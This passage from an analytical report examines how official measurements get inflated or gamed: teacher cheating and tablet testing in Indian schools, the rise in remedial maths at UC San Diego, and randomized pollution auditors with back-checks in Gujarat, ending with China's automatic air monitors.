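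Other teachers gave different reasons. One said the questions were too hard for the children, so teachers had to tell them the answers. Another wrote answers on the board for pupils to copy. Singh and Berg say they cannot tell from their interviews how common each motive was.

The consequences that teachers feared may have been rare. An early version of the research, presented at a seminar as *Myths of Official Measurement*, compared schools just above and just below the boundaries between grades. These schools are much alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the grade itself. The analysis produced little evidence that the scores had led to any change through accountability.

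### What the level and the ranking can each support

The official scores overstated how much pupils knew but still gave some information about how they ranked. Suppose one pupil would score 20 without cheating and another would score 50. If cheating adds 45 points to the weaker pupil's score and 30 to the stronger pupil's, the official scores are 65 and 80. Both are far too high and the gap between them has halved, but the order is still right.

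Singh and Berg ranked schools by their official scores and again by the retest. On average, a school that stood 20 percentile places above another in the retest stood 9 places above it in the official mathematics ranking and 11 in Hindi. These gaps would be 20 if the rankings agreed perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. Singh and Berg call the correlation strong, although "moderate" seems a better word. The true agreement is probably somewhat closer than these figures suggest, because the schools are small and half the pupils were missing, which makes the retest ranking noisy. The official ranking was also very stable from year to year, but that is weaker evidence because a school that cheats by the same amount every year will also keep its place.

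A ministry needs the level of scores to know how many children can read, whether schools have improved since 2012, or whether an individual child has mastered this year's material. The official scores would have misled it on all three. It needs only the ranking to choose which schools to help when it can help a fixed number. A rough calculation, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, suggests that about two in five of the schools in the lowest fifth by official mathematics score would also be in the lowest fifth on the retest. In Hindi it would be about half. Choosing schools at random would get one in five right, so the official ranking is useful for deciding where to send help first, but it is a poor basis for punishing a particular school.

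The state gave priority to schools graded D or E, so its rule depended on the level of a school's score rather than its rank. As scores rose, fewer schools received those grades, until only 3 per cent qualified. A rule that gave priority to the lowest-scoring fifth would have kept selecting schools however inflated the scores became.

The ranking may have stayed accurate only because nobody was paying attention to it. Officials looked at grades, which depend on the level of the scores, so a school had no reason to outrank its neighbours. Singh and Berg warn that if the state began to reward rank, teachers might distort that too. Economists have designed teacher bonus schemes that need only rankings, and such a scheme would give teachers a reason to distort them.

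### Testing on tablets in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh, which has a better record of running government programmes, wanted to send parents report cards comparing local schools. The report cards would be worthless if schools could inflate their results, so in February 2019 the government tried testing pupils on tablets. *Improving Administrative Data at Scale* (Singh, 2024) reports the results of the trial, which covered grade 4 in 2,462 private and government schools in Prakasam district.

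A computer randomly assigned groups of neighbouring schools to tablets or paper. The researchers then reassigned 191 schools, under a rule fixed beforehand, so that all schools in the same village used the same method. This left 1,694 schools in the tablet group and 768 in the paper group. Pupils in both groups took the same multiple-choice tests in mathematics, English and Telugu, the state's main language. Teachers ran the paper test in their own schools, but each question paper had three versions and the answers were marked centrally. The paper group therefore already had precautions like those for grade 8 in Madhya Pradesh.

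Tablets made cheating harder in several ways. Each child saw one question at a time, so neighbours had little to copy from, and a teacher couldn't easily help the whole class at once. Nobody could change the answers afterwards. An official from the level of administration just above the schools also had to bring the tablets and collect them, so an outsider was in the school during the test. This official was a government employee with other duties, not an independent inspector. Because the trial introduced the tablets and the visitor together, its results can't show which mattered more.

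On average, pupils tested on paper scored 21 to 28 points higher than pupils tested on tablets, depending on the subject. Children who had never used a tablet might do badly for that reason alone, so Singh's team retested pupils from both groups on paper, under its own supervision, within two weeks. It completed the retest in 117 schools. The table, calculated from the results in Singh's working paper, shows how far official scores were above or below retest scores.

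| Subject | Tablet score minus retest | Paper score minus retest | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2 | 15 | 17 |
| Telugu | −4 | 12 | 16 |
| Mathematics | −3 | 17 | 20 |

The tablet scores were close to the retest scores, and the small shortfalls could be due to chance or unfamiliarity with tablets. The working paper reports that the paper test exaggerated scores by 16 to 20 points, but those figures are the difference between the paper and tablet groups. The paper-test scores were 12 to 17 points higher than the retest scores.

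Even the direct figure may understate the inflation. Pupils were randomly assigned to a paper group or a tablet group, yet the paper group did somewhat better on the retest. Singh suspects that some teachers had used leftover question papers for revision. If so, they unintentionally prepared their pupils for the retest, which raised the retest scores and hid part of the inflation.

Retests are too expensive to run in every school, so Singh also tried a statistical method that researchers had used in Italy. It flags a class when its average is very high and its pupils have unusually similar scores, choose the same answers, and leave almost nothing blank. In the paper group the method flagged 38 to 43 per cent of classes, depending on the subject, compared with 2 to 5 per cent in the tablet group. In southern Italy, researchers had flagged 14 per cent of classes in mathematics and 11 per cent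 in language.

The retest provided a check on the method. In schools the method had flagged, official scores were 17 to 21 points above the retest scores, while in the other schools the two roughly matched. Singh concludes that a government could monitor its exams cheaply with this method. It works well for estimating how common cheating is, but an excellent class can produce the same pattern honestly, so a flag doesn't prove that a particular teacher cheated. Teachers who knew how the method worked could also avoid being flagged by telling pupils to make a few different mistakes.

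The trial gives another reason to be careful with rankings. In mathematics and Telugu, private schools scored about 3 points higher than government schools on paper but 5 or 6 points lower on tablets. In English, private schools stayed ahead on tablets, by a smaller margin. Private schools probably inflated scores more, perhaps because they compete for fee-paying parents, although the trial did not test that. A parent who used the paper results to choose between the two would have been misled about which did better in mathematics and Telugu.

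### What a single trial cannot show

Teachers in Prakasam encountered the tablets only once, so they had no time to find a way around them. Singh cites an earlier Indian programme that used technology to reduce absence among health workers. The programme worked at first but soon collapsed, with the tacit agreement of more senior officials. An official who brings tablets to the same schools every year might also start to ignore cheating. Singh therefore recommends repeating independent retests in a sample of schools after any such reform.

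The trial also covered one grade in one district, and the scores carried no bonuses or penalties. Nobody knows whether tablets would work as well if teachers' pay depended on the results. Cost seems a smaller obstacle. The district tested all its fourth-graders in ten working days with about 3,500 tablets, and Singh estimates that at a larger scale the tablets would cost about 50 US cents per pupil tested.

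Another weakness is that the trial was registered late. Researchers often register a trial before it starts so that others can check whether they changed their plans after seeing the data. The registry entry, Singh's *Using tablet-based testing to reduce cheating in large-scale student assessments* (2020), can't serve that purpose because it dates from June 2020, more than a year after the pupils sat the tests. This is less of a concern for the main comparison, which is simple and shows a large effect, than for the difference between private and government schools, which was one of several comparisons Singh tried.

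### A school-management programme that succeeded on paper

The retests in Madhya Pradesh were originally part of an evaluation of Shaala Siddhi, a state programme that aimed to improve the management of nearly 25,000 schools, including those with poor exam grades. Karthik Muralidharan and Abhijeet Singh's *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?* (2020) reports the evaluation, an experiment that compared schools in the programme with similar schools outside it. Muralidharan and Singh needed test scores they could trust, so they collected their own in July 2016, February 2017 and February 2018. The February 2017 round also served as the audit of the official exam.

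The programme was a success according to its paperwork, and the government named some participating schools "champions" for carrying it out well. But the experiment found no improvement in any outcome, including pupils' learning. Singh and Berg attribute the contrast to a bureaucracy that rewards compliance and the appearance of activity, and judges a programme by whether staff have completed the forms.

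A school can truthfully report that it has carried out every step of a management programme while its pupils learn no more than before, much as a self-driving car company can count disengagements correctly without measuring how safe its cars are. Tablets and outside markers would not have helped, because the reports described what staff had done rather than what pupils could do.

The evaluation has not yet completed peer review. Muralidharan's February 2026 CV lists it as revised and resubmitted to a journal, with a new draft from November 2025. But its main finding rests on tests that neither the schools nor the officials running the programme controlled. The programme was nevertheless expanded across India.

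## High school grades and the mathematics placement exam at UC San Diego

Andhra Pradesh tried testing pupils on tablets because its government did not trust schools to report their own results. The University of California (UC), by contrast, gave up an outside check on what schools reported. In 2020 its governing board, the regents, voted to stop considering the SAT and ACT, national admissions tests that high schools neither write nor mark. A faculty task force had advised keeping them, but the regents worried that scores reflected race and family wealth more than academic preparation, and that the requirement discouraged good applicants. From the class entering in 2021, admissions offices had to judge applicants mainly by what their high schools reported.

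UC San Diego tests many students' mathematics after admitting them, so it could check their high school grades against the results. A workgroup of professors and administrators made that comparison in the university's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025).

### Before and after admission

Two readers score each application from 1 to 5, using grades, courses, short essays and activities. They see how an applicant's grades compare with those of other applicants from the same school. This gives some protection against generous marking, because an A does not stand out where everyone gets one. But the comparison only ranks applicants within a school, so it can't show how much mathematics the school's best pupils know. Readers also ignore the intended subject, so applicants to engineering and history with the same record should get the same score.

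The mathematics department gives its placement exam to students who need mathematics for their degree and have not shown in some other way that they are ready for a particular course. The result decides where they start and cannot cost them their place at the university. High schools have no control over the exam, and students have a reason to try, since a low result adds courses to their degree. It is a good second measurement, but it arrives too late for the admissions decision. (The department will even use an SAT score if a student sends one in after being admitted.)

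The lowest course, Math 2, began in 2016 to fill gaps in high school mathematics for fewer than 100 students a year. In autumn 2024 the department redesigned it to cover grades 1 to 8 and added Math 3B for high school material. The precalculus courses, Math 3C and 4C, are above these. The yearly counts come from the UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*. "Under-resourced" schools are California public schools where more than 75 per cent of pupils qualify for free or cheaper meals, are learning English or are in foster care.

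| Autumn | First-year students | Math 2 | Math 2 and 3B | All courses below calculus | From under-resourced schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,997 | 48 (0.8%) | 48 (0.8%) | 864 (14.4%) | 1,039 (17.3%) |
| 2020 | 6,449 | 32 (0.5%) | 32 (0.5%) | 897 (13.9%) | 814 (12.6%) |
| 2021 | 7,516 | 191 (2.5%) | 191 (2.5%) | 1,517 (20.2%) | 894 (11.9%) |
| 2022 | 6,551 | 390 (6.0%) | 390 (6.0%) | 1,852 (28.3%) | 1,790 (27.3%) |
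| 2023 | 6,992 | 490 (7.0%) | 490 (7.0%) | 1,891 (27.0%) | 1,850 (26.5%) |
| 2024 | 7,319 | 528 (7.2%) | 916 (12.5%) | 1,576 (21.5%) | 1,799 (24.6%) |
| 2025 | 7,799 | 665 (8.5%) | 921 (11.8%) | 1,283 (16.5%) | 1,553 (19.9%) |

The number of entrants below high school level rose from 32 in 2020 to 921 in 2025, about one in eight of the class. Most of them, about one in twelve of the class, were also below middle school level. The first version of the report said that one in eight were below *middle* school level, and the workgroup corrected it on 24 November 2025, after it had attracted wide attention. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Ivy League brought back the SAT. Should UC follow?* (2026) gave one in twelve as the share below high school level.

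Starting the comparison in 2020 also makes the headline increase look larger, because that year had the lowest count. The increase from 2019 is nineteenfold.

### Did a ban on calculators produce the rise?

Just Equations, a non-profit that works on equity in mathematics education, pointed out that the placement exam had changed. The department had discouraged calculators until 2023 and banned them in 2024, but the workgroup's report did not mention the ban. The share of entrants in Math 2 and 3B rose from 7.0 to 12.5 per cent that year, although slightly fewer students came from under-resourced schools.

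The department replied that the steepest growth came between 2020 and 2022, when the calculator policy stayed the same. It attributed the 2024 jump mainly to a higher entry standard for Math 3C. The department had raised the standard because 34 per cent of students in that course failed in autumn 2023, and it sent many students to the new Math 3B instead. The total number of students below calculus fell in 2024, which the department took as strong evidence that the ban had kept nobody out of calculus.

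The reply settles the question for the early years but not for 2024, when the calculator ban and the new standard took effect together. The ban could hurt students who struggle with arithmetic without affecting those close to calculus level, in which case the total number of students placed below calculus would not change. The department says the exam's questions are mostly conceptual and a calculator would not help much. This is plausible, but the department published no comparison of results with and without a calculator.

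The reply also weakens the thirtyfold figure, because it means the 2025 count uses a stricter standard than the 2020 count. By 2023, before either change, the number had already grown about fifteenfold, from 32 to 490. The department defends the stricter standard by citing failure rates in Math 3B, which were between 37 and 51 per cent in each term of the course's first year and fell to 15 per cent in autumn 2025 after a further adjustment. The old standard had therefore probably hidden some of the problem.

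Another change in who took the exam could have affected even the early counts. When applicants had to take the SAT or ACT, the department could place many of them by those scores. The workgroup says in a footnote that a much smaller share of the class probably had to take the placement exam then. Some students who would once have started in precalculus because of an SAT score may now be placed in Math 2. The footnote gives no estimate of how many.

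The share of entrants who start anywhere below calculus doubled between 2020 and 2022, but by 2025 it had fallen back to 16.5 per cent, not far above the 14.4 per cent of 2019. However, the students who are behind now are much further behind than those in earlier years.

### Good grades in advanced courses

High school records gave little warning of this. Of the students below middle school level in autumn 2024, 94 per cent had gone beyond the three years of mathematics that UC requires. About 42 per cent had completed precalculus or calculus, and another 44 per cent had taken statistics as their last course. More than a quarter of the students in Math 2 had a perfect 4.0 average in high school mathematics, and the class as a whole averaged 3.65, an A-minus (Hoodline, 2025).

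Across the entering class, the correlation between mathematics grades and placement results was only about 0.25. This understates how informative grades are across all applicants, because UC San Diego had already selected these students largely for their high grades, and a measure looks less informative among people who all score well on it. Height, similarly, is probably a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional basketball team. But the low correlation is still a problem for the admissions office, which has to choose among applicants with similar grades.

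The mismatch doesn't show that schools graded dishonestly. A grade can reflect homework and attendance, and it covers that year's course rather than what a student remembers from earlier ones. A student may earn an honest A in statistics but have forgotten how to add fractions. The department interviewed six tutors who worked with Math 2 students, and several said that students had not studied mathematics for a year or more. Others described classes that were easy to pass, and one suspected heavy use of AI or online tools. The gap between grades and readiness is partly a coverage gap and partly an inflation gap, and the placement results don't show how much each contributes.

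In autumn 2023 the department also gave 138 Math 2 students an anonymous test of material from grades 1 to 8, without calculators. According to Hoodline, 61 per cent could not round 374,518 to the nearest hundred, and 25 per cent could not fill the blank in 7 + 2 = __ + 6. The test did not count towards anyone's grade, so some students may not have tried hard. In *Crisis Construction*, Bello, who opposes bringing back the SAT, objects that such small samples cannot support conclusions about admissions across UC. He is right, since these students were already in the lowest course. The test can still show what those students needed to learn, which was its purpose.

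### Which explanations fit the counts

The workgroup blamed the pandemic, grade inflation, the loss of test scores and more admissions from under-resourced schools. The first three affected every UC campus. When San Diego's mathematics department surveyed the other campuses, they reported that the number of entrants not ready for precalculus had doubled or tripled since 2019. If those reports are accurate, the shared causes explain a large increase at every campus, but not one as large as San Diego's.

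In 2021 the number of students in Math 2 rose from 32 to 191, while the share of students from under-resourced schools fell slightly, so an increase in students from those schools cannot explain the first jump. The 2021 class was the first to apply without test scores and the first to have spent much of its last two school years in the pandemic, so the counts cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

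In 2022 UC San Diego doubled its intake from under-resourced schools, partly by accepting 44 per cent of their applicants instead of 35 per cent. Of that year's 199 additional Math 2 students, 159 came from those schools. Part of the rise in Math 2 enrolment therefore came from a change in which students the university admitted.

By a rough calculation, the change in the mix of students accounts for about 150 of the 730 extra students who needed remedial mathematics in 2025 compared with 2021. Between those years, the share needing it rose from 12 to 32 per cent among students from under-resourced schools, and from 1.3 to 6.9 per cent among everyone else. If the 2025 class had contained the same proportion of students from under-resourced schools as the 2021 class, about 770 students would have needed remedial courses instead of 921. The rest of the increase reflects worse results in both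 groups and the stricter placement standard. Some of the worse results may also be due to easier admission, since a campus that accepts more applicants from the same schools will usually admit lower-ranked ones.

Grade inflation is harder to measure. Students in remedial courses had slightly higher school grades in 2023 than in 2020. A more serious problem is that schools grade differently. The workgroup tested statistically whether they all apply the same standard and firmly rejected the idea. Grades are therefore unreliable even for ranking applicants from different schools. The chair of the UCSD Department of Mathematics says on a department web page that dropping the tests drove severe grade inflation. Dropping them may have worsened inflation by giving grades more weight, but it cannot have started it, because the task force had found substantial inflation by 2020.

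The case for the SAT rests on the department's finding, over more than two decades, that the mathematics score predicts placement better than anything else it knows about a student. But the workgroup also says in a footnote that UC San Diego never used the scores "in a robust manner" when choosing whom to admit. Dropping the requirement should therefore not have changed the class much, unless it had been discouraging weaker students from applying. That is possible, since the number of Californian applicants to UC rose 18 per cent between 2020 and 2024.

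According to the Los Angeles Times, Michal Kurlaender of UC Davis found that high school grades had not become any worse at predicting results at UC over 15 years. She also found that the share of UC freshmen from California's public schools who had taken precalculus or calculus fell from 95 per cent in 2017 to 83 per cent in 2024, a decline that began before the pandemic. Overall grades may still predict overall success across UC while mathematics grades are a poor guide to who needs remedial mathematics at San Diego.

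### The Math Index

For the 2025 class, the admissions office calculated a separate average for mathematics grades and used it to turn away some applicants to courses that require calculus. It also raised the admission standard somewhat for applicants from under-resourced schools. Several hundred applicants lost offers as a result, but the number of students in remedial mathematics rose from 916 to 921.

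The workgroup proposed a better use of the same records, a Math Index that estimates the probability that an applicant, once admitted, would need Math 2 or 3B. A statistical model calculates the index from the applicant's grades, the number and type of mathematics courses they took, how recently they took one, and which high school they attended. The weight given to each factor is based on the placement results of earlier entering classes. Like the adjustment of state test trends described earlier, the index uses past results from a second measure to correct a biased score.

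Admissions staff could refuse applicants above some cutoff, or keep a running total of the remedial students they expect:

expected remedial students = sum over admitted students of (probability of enrolling × Math Index)

An applicant with an index of 0.6 and a 25 per cent chance of enrolling adds 0.15 to the total. The workgroup wanted no more than 300 such students in 2026–27. The index would apply only to applicants whose chosen subject requires calculus.

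The university can't fully check the index, because it never learns how the applicants it rejects would have done. The workgroup suggested admitting a small random sample of applicants without using the index, which campus rules allow for up to 2 per cent of admitted students. Including the high school in the index improves the prediction, but it also lowers a strong student's predicted results if earlier students from the same school did poorly. An individual test score would let that student prove the prediction wrong.

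### The unsettled decision on admissions tests

A majority of the workgroup asked UC to reconsider the SAT and ACT, and more than 3,000 of UC's roughly 20,000 faculty members have since signed letters calling for the tests' return. The faculty admissions board announced a review in June 2026 but withdrew the plan in July. Days later, the regents' chair asked for a recommendation by June 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *UC regents set firm, faster 2027 deadline on whether to bring back*, 2026). As of November 2026, UC has decided only that students applying this year and next year will not need scores.

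That month, John Friedman of Brown University told the regents that students at 12 elite private colleges who scored 1600 on the SAT earned first-year grades 0.43 points higher than those who scored 1200, even among students of the same race, sex and family income. Jesse Rothstein of UC Berkeley disagreed, replying that the SAT adds a little information but largely measures family background. Friedman's result is good evidence that the score reflects something besides income, though UC admits a much wider range of students than those colleges do.

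UC could instead use the test that California's public schools already give in 11th grade. Rothstein said it might predict about as well, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026). But results on state tests have often looked better than results on the national assessment, and using the test for university admissions would give schools a new reason to drill students for it.

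### Who paid, and who had a reason to look

The first people harmed were students who arrived with good grades and discovered that they might need up to a year of preparatory courses before calculus. UC San Diego's *Math Preparation Workgroup* (2025), an earlier study, found that only 46 per cent of those who started in Math 2 between 2017 and 2019 graduated within four years, compared with 74 per cent of all students who entered in 2019. The 46 per cent figure covers only 298 students, all from before the surge. From 2017 to 2023, about 24 per cent of those placed in Math 2 withdrew from or did badly in the first course of the easier calculus sequence, compared with roughly 10 per cent of those who went straight into it. Weak mathematics may not be the only cause, since these students may have needed help in other subjects too.

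Barnum (2025), in *What the internet backlash over remedial math at UC San Diego misses*, is sceptical that UC would have done these students a favour by rejecting them, and cites a study which found that attending a UC college raised students' chances of graduating on time. Across UC, first-year retention and four-year graduation have reached record levels.

The gap also strained the mathematics department, which had to find extra instructors at short notice in 2023 and could still take only 480 of the students who needed Math 2. More than 80 per cent of the campus's degree subjects require some mathematics, and each course builds on the one before. If the department overlooked the gap, students would fail the next course, so it had a strong reason to measure what they knew. A high school that had given an A to a future Math 2 student faced none of these problems, and the workgroup recommended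 that someone start telling such schools about these placements.

San Diego was also unusually well equipped to detect these problems, since it hosts the statewide project that develops mathematics placement tests. The chair of its faculty senate wrote in the UC San Diego Academic Senate's *Academic Senate Chair* (2025) that the same problems were probably "flying under the radar elsewhere". Until recently, Berkeley offered no mathematics courses below calculus, and it had never required students to take a placement test before entering a mathematics course. In spring 2024, its mathematics chair asked San Diego how to set up such a test.

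## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the experiment that changed who pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Companies hire their financial auditors in the same way, and AI developers choose many of the outsiders who test their models. In Gujarat, four economists and the state regulator changed the arrangement for about half of a group of factories and compared the results.

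### Buying an audit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Its own inspections seemed to be failing, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take samples of waste water and chimney gas, and send their report to the plant and the board.

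The court set rules to keep auditors honest. An audit team can take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm can audit the same plant for only three years running, and the board can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files false reports. But a plant that disliked its auditor's findings could hire another firm, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that, according to auditors and plants, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At these prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements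 they reported.

The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use against polluters and reviewed them mostly as a formality, which made it safer to file a false one. An association of dye manufacturers argued for abolishing the audits because the board neglected them. The High Court refused and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of its office", according to TaxGuru.

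The board did act on pollution it had measured itself. In the year before the trial, it cut off utilities at least once to about 10 per cent of the plants in the study. An honest audit could therefore do a plant serious harm if the board believed it.

### Four changes for half the plants

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

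- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks* on a random 20 per cent of readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
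- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still audited under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. These visits gave the researchers a second measurement of ordinary audits.

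### Why false readings cluster just below the limit

The legal limit for dust and soot in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

A plant can avoid a penalty with any reading below 150, so a reading of 60 protects it no better than one of 140. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a result just inside the limit also attracts less attention than a remarkably clean one. If the true figure is 170, an auditor who reports 140 can blame the difference on measurement error more easily than one who reports 60.

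The band was also convenient for auditors to report when nobody had measured a plant. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the audits did, so the audits apparently made some plants look dirtier than they were. The board could not distinguish these plants from those that barely complied or were breaking the law.

Clustering alone doesn't prove dishonesty. Cleaning up costs money, so plants might do just enough to meet the limit, or the authorities might have set the limit where most plants could just meet it. But the back-checks did not cluster in the same band, as they would have in either case.

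Across all the pollutants, 55.7 per cent of back-check readings were within the limits, compared with 84.5 per cent of audit readings. The finding that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported compliance is based on this difference. About 44 per cent of back-check readings were over the limit, so if auditors rarely reported compliant readings as violations, they reported roughly two-thirds of violations as compliance.

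These figures describe the plants that the colleges visited, which were not a random sample of the plants under the old rules. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules.

Advance notice can't explain most of the discrepancy between the auditors' and back-checkers' results. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, while back-checkers arrived unannounced, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. But auditors under the new rules also arranged their visits in advance, and the discrepancy there was much smaller.

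### The same firms under both sets of rules

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, and cut the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39 per cent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, while back-checks of those plants found 14 per cent there.

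Between a quarter and just over a third of plants in each group did not submit an audit in a given year, so the plants that did might have differed between the groups. When Duflo and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of plant that were less likely to submit, the reduction in false reports was 19 points instead of 23.

Letting auditors volunteer for the new rules could also have distorted the results. If honest firms were keener to join, the results might reflect who volunteered rather than what the rules did. But some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Comparing each firm with itself removes any lasting difference between firms in honesty, skill or equipment. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

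This comparison also makes it unlikely that higher pay worked simply by giving firms more money for equipment and staff, since they could have used those at all their plants. It is less conclusive about accuracy, because the 18-point figure compares only what auditors reported. In the smaller set of plants with back-checks, the same-firm comparison still suggested greater accuracy, but the difference could have been due to chance.

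A firm with several teams could also have sent its most careful team to the plants where someone might check. The new rules would still have caused the improvement, but a regulator that extended them to every plant might see a smaller improvement, because there would not be enough careful teams to cover them all.

### Why the four changes cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, and the trial was too small to test each change on a separate group. The changes probably also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would win more customers even if a central pool paid the fees. If the board assigned auditors at random but kept fees at the old level, many auditors could not afford to take real measurements.

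Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price. On average, an auditor could still have made more money by inventing the readings. The risk of getting caught and losing future work probably outweighed the extra profit.

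The accuracy bonus began a year after the other three changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, and no comparison group had the other three changes without the bonus.

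### What a one-in-five chance of a check can deter

A simple calculation, which is illustrative and not a result of the trial, shows how a few checks can threaten an auditor who lies habitually. Suppose an auditor falsifies the reports for all 15 plants, and each plant has an independent 0.2 chance of a back-check. The chance of escaping every check is

0.8<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 per cent, even though the checkers visit only three of the 15 plants on average.

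An auditor who falsifies only one report escapes 80 per cent of the time, so the cost of getting caught has to be high. Suppose it is the loss of a year's fees, 15 × 45,000 = 675,000 rupees. If the auditor falsifies k reports, lying pays when the bribe for each one is more than

675,000 × (1 − 0.8<sup>k</sup>) ÷ k

| False reports (k) | Chance of escaping every check | Bribe per report above which lying pays |
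|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 135,000 rupees |
| 5 | 33% | 91,000 rupees |
| 15 | 3.5% | 43,000 rupees |

An auditor who lies at every plant is almost certain to get caught, but can accept the smallest bribe from each because the auditor can lose only one year's income, however many reports are false. Even that bribe, 43,000 rupees, is well above the 24,000 that plants typically paid for a whole audit, so on these assumptions the checks would deter most lying.

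The assumptions are generous, though. Pollution can change a lot in ten days, so one mismatch proves little. If a check exposes a false report only half the time, the chance of escaping detection in all 15 rises from 3.5 to 21 per cent. The board must also be willing to punish, and in the first year of the trial nobody had told auditors the consequences of inaccuracy. Finally, auditors must not know where the checkers will go. This condition failed when some financial audit firms learned in advance which of their audits inspectors would examine.

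### Less pollution, but little more compliance

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

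Average pollution could fall without many more plants complying, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, nearly seven times the limit of 30.

The worst polluters also had the most to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent of cases. A plant at 12 times the limit could therefore greatly reduce its risk by halving its emissions, even though it would still be breaking the law.

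The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average. They are right that real extremes should count, but a result that depends on so few plants could easily differ in another trial.

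They also roughly estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Gujarat after the trial

Gujarat adopted at least part of the package. On 23 January 2015, the board changed its rules to require random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Its summary of the new rules doesn't mention central payment or a bonus for accuracy. The board was still using random assignment in 2020, when it announced that it would allot auditors for the coming year "through randomization" (Simpliance, *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment*, 2020).

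The reports still had problems. India's national public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed those of 26 plants, including power stations and refineries, for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Its *Other important issues*, a chapter of a May 2022 report, found that air readings in the audits did not match those from the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports calculated the plant's total air pollution load, and five of those calculations were wrong. The board did not publish the reports, so outsiders could not compare them with other evidence.

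The mismatch doesn't show that auditors had gone back to protecting their clients, because readings from different days will differ anyway and the chapter does not say whether the auditors' figures were too low. But a second measurement helps little unless someone investigates the disagreement, and the board was short of people to do so. The state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, and by March 2021, 105 of the remaining 513 were vacant.

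Random assignment has also spread beyond Gujarat. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) excused an intermediate class of polluting industries from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly audit by an auditor the board had picked at random. Because the audit replaced the board's own routine visits, a false report was harder to notice.

National rules issued on 29 August 2025 also allocate auditors at random, according to TaxTMI. A government-appointed agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Random allocation stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but the agency will need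 something like back-checks to know whether the auditor took the measurements.

### China's automatic air monitors

Local officials in China had a reason to understate air pollution because their superiors judged them partly on it. Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, describe an award for model cities that from 2003 required at least 80 per cent of days in a year to be "blue sky days", with a pollution index of 100 or less. A day at 101 counted against the city as much as a day at 200, so officials had the same reason as Gujarat's auditors to report readings just below a cutoff.

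The central government began introducing automatic monitoring in 2014, so that local officials no longer controlled the readings. Cities switched on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this to compare reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, just before and just after each switch. Traffic, factories and weather are unlikely to change suddenly on the day of the switch, so a jump in the figures probably comes from a change in reporting.

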